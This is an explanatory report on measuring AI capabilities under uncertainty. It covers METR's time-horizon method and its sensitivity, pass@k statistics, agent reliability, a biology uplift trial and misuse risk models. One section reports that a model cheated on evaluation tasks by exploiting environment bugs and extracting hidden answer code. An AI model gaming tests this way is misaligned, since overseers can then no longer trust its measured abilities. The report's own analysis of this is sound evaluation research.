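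ARC Prize now reports both results, labelled, because it considers them answers to different questions. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, which a government institute needs when it tracks several companies. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. That is closer to what a customer would get, and a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability should also prefer the higher result. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own programs, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together. An attacker would have tools too, so a misuse evaluation may need this third condition most.

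### How METR calculates a time horizon

Choices made after the test can matter as much as the set-up. METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of task, is the best-documented example. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which proposed it, defines the X% time horizon as the length of task that a model completes about X% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it works for two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

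METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. To time a task, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow person affects this mean less than an ordinary average. When METR has no usable human time, it uses an estimate, usually from a researcher.

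To test a model, METR first tries out harnesses on a small, separate set of tasks, so that it doesn't tune the set-up on the main set. It then runs the agent on each task in the main set, usually six to eight times, and checks whether the agent ran out of computing budget or cheated. This produces a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length.

METR summarises the list with a curve. If *p* is the chance that a model succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is:

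log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

This resembles NIST's model of question difficulty, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of *h* as the ability. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length multiplying the odds of success by 2 to the power −*β*. METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

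The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so log 4 = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*), and solving for *t* gives:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

METR's corrected figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve rather than from separate measurements, so a change in the results for very short tasks can move both.

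METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from its collection, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task. It fits the curve to the new sample, repeats the procedure many times and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Because the procedure redraws the tasks, the interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the collection.

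The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors listed the metric's limitations for METR and wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### What METR found when it changed the analysis

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation and published a study of how much other choices would change the results. A leftover penalty on steep slopes, a technique called regularization, had made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

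The selection of tasks mattered most. About 230 tasks must cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the type of task that is common at a given length strongly influences the result. METR estimates that this often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction. This is the only large source of variation that the published intervals already include.

METR also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, since developers could have trained on them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded nearly every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks,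 and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the horizon fell because a few long tasks have a large effect on the estimate.

#### Why better results can lower the horizon

METR next examined the shape of the curve by artificially changing Opus 4.6's results, turning every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

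This happens because a few surprising failures can change the slope of the whole curve. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks. If a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on these tasks, even a few failures make it a very poor fit. The calculation therefore produces a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks. Because the curve has only one slope, it also becomes shallower for long tasks and falls to 50% at a longer task length. The collection has no tasks over 30 hours, so few results can correct the curve at that end.

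The published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 before the change and 0.95 after it. Both curves predict roughly 61% success at a task length of about 5.5 hours. The steep curve predicts higher success on shorter tasks, with 98% for a ten-minute task compared with 93% for the shallow curve. It predicts lower success on longer tasks and falls to 50% at a task length three hours shorter than the shallow curve does.

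METR therefore tried other curves. One version gave all models the same slope, another assumed that a model always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing, and several dropped the logistic shape altogether. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and used the rest to predict models' results on the omitted family. The common-slope version, which gives Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon than the published curve does, predicted best, but only slightly better than the published curve and several others.

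#### Errors in the human times

The published intervals treat the human times as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, based on tasks that several people completed. For tasks that nobody timed, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks with overestimated times are more likely to appear among the longest in the collection, so the errors tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

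As a simple check, METR treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. In METR's other method, SIMEX, the analyst adds more random error to the human times, records how the horizon changes as the error grows, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This lowers the published horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR warns against relying on that figure because it can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for leading models.

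The table below shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under combinations of three of these choices. The last two columns and the 11 hours 59 minutes in the first column are METR's figures. The other three figures in the first column follow from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | Private tasks only, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as published | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
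| Logistic, same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Logistic, at least 0.5% failures | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

Switching to a common slope alone lowers the horizon by about 30%, and adjusting for errors in the human times alone lowers it by 36%. Making both changes gives a horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes, compared with about 5.4 hours if their effects were independent, because both partly correct the same overestimate.

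METR notes that the estimates from reasonable choices mostly fall within its very wide confidence intervals. That is reassuring about the intervals, but every alternative in the table is lower than the published figure. The interval alone gives readers no reason to expect the true value to be below 12 hours rather than above it.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual harness, a problem that no choice of curve could solve. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

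METR's standard rule is to count such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the attempts, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task in the collection.

Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks legitimately, so it probably understates the model's ability. Discarding the attempts assumes that they resemble the rest, but the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about its time horizon, and METR had no other results for those tasks. Counting the attempts as successes measures how often the model can pass by any means, which might interest someone studying how models evade controls but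 is a poor measure of software engineering ability.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the most serious threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have thought the conclusion depended on the horizon.

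### Objections to the time horizon

Some critics doubt that the data support the conclusions readers draw from them. *How to game the METR plot*, a late-2025 essay, points out that leading models' horizons that year lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original collection had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours. The essay adds that a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on the few types of task in the one-to-four-hour range, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises.

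METR largely accepts the point about numbers, and it enlarged the collection after these criticisms. The author who listed the metric's limitations for METR considers it pointless to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. He still defends the long-run trend, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019 and a twofold error in any one of them barely changes the growth rate.

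The same essay suggested that the logistic curve might produce the exponential trend. A METR employee replied with a different curve that gave much the same trend. He thought the trend appears because the tasks' lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. The essayist accepted that the curve probably didn't matter. Another reader was less reassured, noting that Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon even though their overall scores were 75% and 70%. The horizon estimates therefore depend heavily on whether human time is a good scale for difficulty.

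Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that scale on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, the relation was close to the straight line METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters most for the part of the trend where models' horizons were passing through that range, and less for recent models, whose horizons are well above it.

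The human times have drawn the harshest criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed about three successful human attempts per task, recruited many of the contractors through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but the largest went only to the fastest person on each task. When METR compared the contractors with its own engineers on problems from its own software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also notes that the confidence intervals leave out all uncertainty about human times.

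METR's later work on errors in the human times confirms that he is right about the intervals, but it covers only random error. It can't detect a bias that all the contractors share, such as unfamiliarity with the software. METR acknowledges this bias and suggests reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge. Read that way, the horizon is still meaningful, but it overstates how much of an experienced engineer's time the model can replace.

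Defenders reply that a constant exaggeration would shift the whole graph without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the exaggeration may grow with task length, because background knowledge saves more time on a long job than on a short one, and the true growth would then be slower. One of METR's own researchers has raised a related concern that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated, not measured, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but it depends on how accurate the human times for long tasks are.

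### Longer and less clear-cut tasks

By May 2026, leading models had come so close to the limit of METR's task collection that METR added a notice calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

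The models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The earlier results therefore depended on the choice of automatically marked tasks, but no reanalysis of the old collection could have revealed this.

Naam makes the same objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that work there is far messier than benchmark tasks, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. This counts against using the horizon to estimate performance on real research, which is different from performance on METR's tasks, but it does not show that METR measured its tasks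 badly.

### How to report the alternatives

The simplest way to report sensitivity is a table with one row for each combination of choices. The developer in the earlier invented example, whose model answered 60 of 100 laboratory questions correctly, had two choices to make. Turning the safeguards off added six correct answers, and a stricter rubric removed four. If the stricter rubric accepts all six of the added answers, the table is:

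| Safeguards | Rubric | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Original | 60% | 50–69% |
| On | Stricter | 56% | 46–65% |
| Off | Original | 66% | 56–75% |
| Off | Stricter | 62% | 52–71% |

A range should include only the rows that describe the situation in question. If the developer wants to know what a determined attacker could get from the model, it should leave out the two rows with the safeguards on. The remaining rows differ only in the rubric, and their results range from 62% to 66%. Since the threshold is 65%, the developer should report that its conclusion depends on the rubric. The two rows with the safeguards on are still useful to a reader who cares about ordinary users.

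An alternative analysis is defensible if a competent analyst could have chosen it to estimate the same target quantity without knowing the result. Developers can check some choices against data, as METR did when it tested which curves predicted the tasks it had left out. They can drop a curve that predicts much worse than the others, even if it gives a convenient answer. Other choices depend on what the developer wants to measure. Data can't settle whether cheating should count as success, so the developer has to justify its rule by the purpose of the test.

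The range should include only results from reasonable analyses, so it should leave out results known to be mistaken. When METR found the unintended penalty in its calculation, it replaced the old figures and recorded the change in a public log. A developer that corrects an error should do the same, and give the old and new values so that readers can see the size of the correction.

The resulting range is not a confidence interval, because the analyses are not a random sample of possible ones and so the range has no stated rate of containing the true value. Adding an unusual analysis can widen the range, while adding ten near-copies of the main analysis leaves it almost unchanged but makes the result look well supported. All the analyses can also share a fault. For example, every horizon in the table for Opus 4.6 relies on the same contractors' times, so the true value for experienced engineers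 could lie outside the whole range.

Each alternative also has its own statistical uncertainty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours under one rule for handling cheating and from 13 to 11,400 hours under another. A report should give an interval for every row and show the range of point estimates separately. If it merges them into one wide band, readers can't tell whether the developer could reduce the uncertainty by running more tasks or would first have to settle a question of method.

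Developers should also choose their main analysis before the test. Someone who tries twelve analyses and then chooses one can usually find a reassuring result, and may do so unintentionally. Developers can write down the model version, safeguards, harness, computing budget, number of attempts, grading rule, treatment of cheating and method of calculation, along with any alternative analyses they plan to run. METR already had a rule for cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can tell that it did not choose the 11.3-hour result because it looked safe.

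During testing, a developer may find a problem that its plan didn't anticipate, such as a harness that deletes the model's reasoning. It should then fix the problem, report the results from before and after the fix, and label the later results as a departure from the plan. The choice among the main result and the planned alternatives does not affect the release decision if they all fall on the same side of a capability threshold. Otherwise, the developer should not present the main result alone as evidence that the model is below the threshold.

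## Differences that an average hides

A single score can mislead readers even when the developer has settled every choice of set-up and analysis, because it averages over real differences between tasks, attempts, languages, users and conditions of use. Opposite decisions can therefore be right for two models with the same average.

### Two models that succeed 5% of the time

Suppose two models each succeed in 5% of their attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The first has a 5% chance on every task, while the second has a 50% chance on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest. If attempts are independent and a model's chance on a task is *p*, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. As *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, known as pass@k, is then:

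pass@k = 1 − the average over all tasks of (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Attempts at each task | First model: tasks solved | Second model: tasks solved | Second model: solved within its tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 88% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | nearly 100% |

After 20 attempts, the first model has solved more than six times as many tasks as the second, which solved almost all the tasks it can solve in its first three attempts. For any given average chance of success, pass@k is highest when the chance is equal on every task. This is because (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance of failing all *k* attempts, curves upwards, so unequal chances raise its average and lower pass@k.

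For an attacker fixed on one target, the first model is more dangerous, because repeated attempts help whatever the target is. With the second model, 20 attempts help only if the target is among the tenth it handles. An attacker who can choose the target, and can find out which ones the second model handles, has a 50% chance of success on the first try with that model, compared with 5% with the first. That advantage grows when a plan needs several successes in a row. The chance that three tasks from that tenth all succeed on the first try is one in eight with the second model, compared with one in 8,000 with the first. Only an attacker who tries a different, randomly chosen task each time faces the same odds with both models, a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries.

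How many retries an estimate should assume depends on how hard it is to recover from a failure. A hacker's program can often check whether an attempt worked and start again within minutes, while a failed laboratory experiment may take weeks and leave the cause of the failure unclear.

### Success rates task by task

Developers can reveal the difference between two such models by counting successes for each task. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software-engineering benchmark, gave GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 three attempts at each task. For web and game tasks, it reports the percentage that each model solved in none, one, two or all three attempts. A table like this would distinguish the two 5% models even with only 100 tasks, because on average the first would solve fewer than one task more than once, and the second about five.

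*Bank-World* (2026) does the same for 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each, and adds a statistic called pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. This suits a bank, which needs an agent to get a transfer right every time. With three attempts, pass^k is about 0.01% for the first 5% model and 1.25% for the second, so the second model scores higher on pass^k despite scoring lower on pass@k. Both statistics require running every task several times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticizes many papers for reporting only the success rate for a single attempt, often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used.

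Observed success rates can be misleading when a model attempts each task only a few times. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, tasks with identical true rates can have different observed ones. A model with a 5% chance of success on every task would fail all eight of eight attempts on about two-thirds of the tasks, and a reader might conclude that it can't do them.

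This matters most when an attacker can make thousands of attempts but the tester could make only ten. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the long-run growth of pass@k depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. For the first 5% model, every 14 or so further attempts halve the share of unsolved tasks, while for the second the share never falls below 90%. Many benchmarks fall in between, and their unsolved share shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts. If that power is one half, halving the unsolved share always takes four times as many attempts. A tester who extrapolates from the average alone cannot tell which pattern applies.

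### Repeated runs of the same agent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how often agents succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (14 in an earlier version), running each task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

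Their measure of outcome consistency uses the share of runs that succeeded on each task, *p̂*:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Consistency was modest for every model, and it did not reliably improve on both benchmarks in the newest models, even though accuracy had risen over the two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group set the temperature to zero where it could, which removes one source of variation, and warns that agents at ordinary settings may be even less reliable. It tried only one harness for each benchmark.

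The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. With many runs, the two 5% models would score 0.81 and 0.90 even though they nearly always fail, so the measure is useful only next to the success rate. With only five runs, the formula also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. On a task where it has an even chance of success, the agent would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

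Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a great deal on GAIA. The group attributes this difference to τ-bench allowing only a narrow set of actions, while on GAIA a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search. A developer that tested rewording only on τ-bench would have missed this sensitivity. Technical faults, such as a tool timing out, did little harm to most models.

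Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but note that the models they tested are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. The newest models they tested date from April and May 2026, so whether GPT-6 Astra is more consistent remains untested.

### Which difference matters for which decision

A developer rarely has room to report every difference. The most useful to report are those that somebody can exploit or that the developer can act on.

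| Decision | Difference to examine | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help an attacker with one fixed target? | Attempts | Success within a realistic number of tries |
| Could it help an attacker who can choose the method? | Tasks | Result for the group of tasks the model does best |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Languages | Result in the language where they are weakest |
| Who should have access? | Users | Separate results for beginners and specialists |
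| Can it act without human review? | Attempts and conditions | Share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds, including with reworded requests |
| Should a hospital buy it? | The hospital's own tasks and languages | Average over those tasks and languages |

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. It asks NIST to recommend that testers report how much results on each task vary between runs, and the worst outcomes alongside the average.

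An average also depends on the mix of tasks. In the invented laboratory test, where DNA made up half the questions, the model scored 80% on DNA, 50% on cells and 25% on proteins, for an average of 60%. If DNA made up 80% of the work in the feared misuse and the other topics 10% each, weighting the scores to match would raise the average to 71.5%. The mix can also change how models compare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks and its difficulty, and that an apparently better agent may just be better at the tasks in the sample.

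Reports on misuse risk should give the maximum score as well as the mean. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers for representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and the number of runs. The number of runs is essential because the maximum tends to rise as runs are added. If a test's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the highest of 5 runs will on average be about 5 points above the mean, and the highest of 20 about 8 points. Developers should also say what the maximum is taken over, such as runs or question topics. The highest score from 20 runs of the whole test is partly luck, whereas a score of 80% on DNA questions reflects a strength that an attacker could use again.

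### From the settings tested to a new one

Developers often release a model into settings they haven't tested. Suppose the model takes the laboratory test in ten languages, with enough questions in each to make sampling error negligible. It averages 60%, and the standard deviation between languages is 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average over all such languages is 60 ± 2.26 × 10/√10, or about 53% to 67%. (The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten languages give only a rough estimate of the spread.)

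That interval does not describe what will happen in an eleventh language. For that, the developer needs a prediction interval, which adds the variance between groups to the squared standard error of the average:

prediction interval = average ± 2.26 × √(between-group variance + SE²)

Here the prediction interval runs from about 36% to 84%. If the developer tested 40 languages and found the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to about 57% to 63%, but the prediction interval would still run from about 40% to 80%. A developer that reports only the confidence interval could conclude that the model is below a 65% threshold in every language, when it may be well above that threshold in many.

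To estimate the between-group variance, an analyst takes the variance of the groups' scores and subtracts the part expected from sampling error, much as NIST's method separates variation between questions from variation within them. The prediction interval also assumes that the new setting resembles the ones tested. If the ten tested languages are all widely spoken and the eleventh is not, its score may fall far outside the interval, and repeating the test in the same ten languages won't fix this.

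### Searching through subgroups

A developer that compares enough subgroups will find some differences that aren't real. If it compares 20 subgroups that are all the same, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Small groups tend to produce the most extreme results. A developer can also exploit chance differences by searching until it finds a group in which the model looks harmless.

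The usual precaution is to name the subgroups before the test and report how many comparisons were made. Partial pooling goes further. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes it as a compromise between analysing each group separately, which ignores what the other groups reveal, and lumping all the data together, which loses the differences. The estimate for each group is a weighted average:

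pooled estimate = *w* × the group's own score + (1 − *w*) × the overall average

*w* = between-group variance / (between-group variance + the group's sampling variance)

Some methods move each group's estimate towards the average, and move it further for small groups because their estimates have a larger sampling variance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a method of this kind for groups of people defined by combinations of attributes such as age and race.

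In the laboratory test, scores differ between topics by much more than sampling error can explain, so pooling changes them only slightly. The DNA score moves from 80% to about 79%, and the protein score moves from 25% to about 28%.

A cancer trial gives the opposite result. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) reanalyses data on one drug in ten types of sarcoma, where response rates ranged from 0 of 2 patients to 7 of 29. These rates vary less than chance would typically produce if the drug worked equally well on all ten types, so a simple estimate of the between-group variance is zero, and the formula gives every type the overall rate of 17%.

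That may be too much pooling. Ten small groups can't establish that the types are the same, and two clustering methods each split them into a high-response and a low-response cluster, though the methods placed two of the ten differently.

In a safety test, too much pooling could hide a dangerous topic. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, combines pooling with a rule that a subgroup qualifies for treatment only if its benefit is likely enough to exceed a preset threshold. A developer could apply a similar rule and clear a topic only if its score is very probably below the capability threshold. After an alarming result in a small group, the developer would then ask more questions on that topic instead of dismissing the result on the basis of pooling alone.

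### Novices in a laboratory

The fullest public evidence on how AI help varies between tasks and people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and the other 77 to use both. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials intended to be harmless in combination, and the models ran without safety classifiers. They registered their plan in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group they came from. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

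The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The table gives the results by task. The risk ratio is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without. Most of the percentages were calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.

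| Task | Internet only | With language models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

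None of these differences is statistically significant. The ratios vary from 0.85 to 1.58, but a common ratio of 1.1 lies within every interval, so the figures don't establish that the models helped more with some tasks than with others. The chat records suggest that they might have, because participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so those two results are not independent.

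The difference in cell culture was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, with success rates of 80% with language models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). The researchers planned this analysis but did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each a distinct skill. If there were no real effect, four such tests would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one P value this low. Other evidence supports some benefit. The group with language models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

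#### The estimate of 1.4

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a model with partial pooling, which also allowed for differences in participants' skill. This model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The better-known figure of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) is its prediction for new participants attempting a new task of the same kind. The model gives a probability of about 86% that the true ratio is above 1.

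The paper also describes 2.62 as a limit on the average benefit per task. An interval for a new task should normally be wider than one for the average, so using 2.62 as a limit on the average is cautious if the five tasks are typical. But five tasks provide little evidence of how much tasks differ, so the interval's width must depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions. The benefit on a task at which language models are unusually good could fall outside the interval.

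#### Differences between participants

Cell culture was the only later task with enough successes to check whether the benefit from the models depended on reasoning ability, biology experience, earlier use of language models or YouTube searches. The researchers found no clear sign that it did. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, but they did not clearly gain more from the models. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the units of text that models process), and heavier use did not predict success.

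These checks were weak. An extra standard deviation of prior experience with language models could have multiplied the benefit, measured in odds, by anything from 0.28 to 1.16. A trial generally needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in benefit between two halves of its sample as to detect an average benefit of the same size. A trial also tests each person under only one condition, so it can't show whether a few novices gained a great deal while others lost time on bad advice. For misuse, those few large gains would matter more than the average benefit.

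#### Experts and newer models

The trial gives good evidence against a very large average benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the main outcome includes a risk ratio of 2.62, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17%.

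The trial provides no direct evidence about experts because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Experts might gain more from a model than novices because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or they might gain less because they already know much of what it could explain. Hong and colleagues favour the first possibility, but testing it would require a separate trial.

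Newer models raise a similar problem. Participants mainly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available in the later weeks. The prediction interval covers new tasks and new novices but not new models, because the trial did not compare model generations. A model that supplied correct DNA sequences might remove the obstacle that held participants back in cloning. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk. A developer that cites the trial as evidence about a 2026 model is therefore assuming that the results carry over to that model, which the trial did not test.

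## Uncertainty in estimates of risk

Even a perfect version of the laboratory trial would have measured only one ingredient of risk, namely how much a model raises a novice's chance of success. An analyst combines it with the other ingredients in a scenario, which specifies who attacks, what they attack and how. For crimes that people attempt repeatedly, the basic formula is:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

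The analyst makes this calculation for a world without the AI model and for a world with it. The difference is the risk that the model adds. A model could change any of the four inputs, for instance by attracting new criminals or by helping existing ones target richer victims.

### Which inputs come from tests

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by a team centred on the research organisation SaferAI, includes a worked example about ransomware, in which criminals break into a small or medium-sized firm, copy its data, encrypt its files and demand payment. The researchers assumed that, without useful AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts per year. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through nine steps, such as breaking in, running code and gaining an administrator's privileges. The most likely success rates for the steps range from 50% to 90%,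 and multiplying all nine gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The annual harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

None of those figures comes from testing an AI model. The researchers took them from crime reports, security companies' surveys and expert review, and the sources often conflict. Two sources suggest that about 30% of victims pay the ransom, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggests at least 56%, possibly because it asked firms about their worst attack. Tests come in only when the researchers estimate what AI would change:

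| Input | Evidence for the world without AI | Evidence for AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Crime and threat reports | Experts' judgment, given a benchmark score |
| Attempts per attacker | Sparse reports and judgment | Experts' judgment, given a benchmark score |
| Chance of success | Security data and expert review, step by step | Test tasks that resemble some steps, plus judgment |
| Damage per success | Surveys of victims and ransom records | Mostly judgment (the researchers doubt that either benchmark says much about ransom size) |

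A test can show that a model exploits a software flaw, but estimating how much more often a real gang would then break into a real firm still requires judgment. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say the use of expert judgment is growing partly to make up for tests that miss real conditions. Several of them also worked on the cyber models. Controlled trials comparing attackers with and without AI would measure the change in success directly, but nobody can run such a trial with a state's best hackers attacking a weapons maker.

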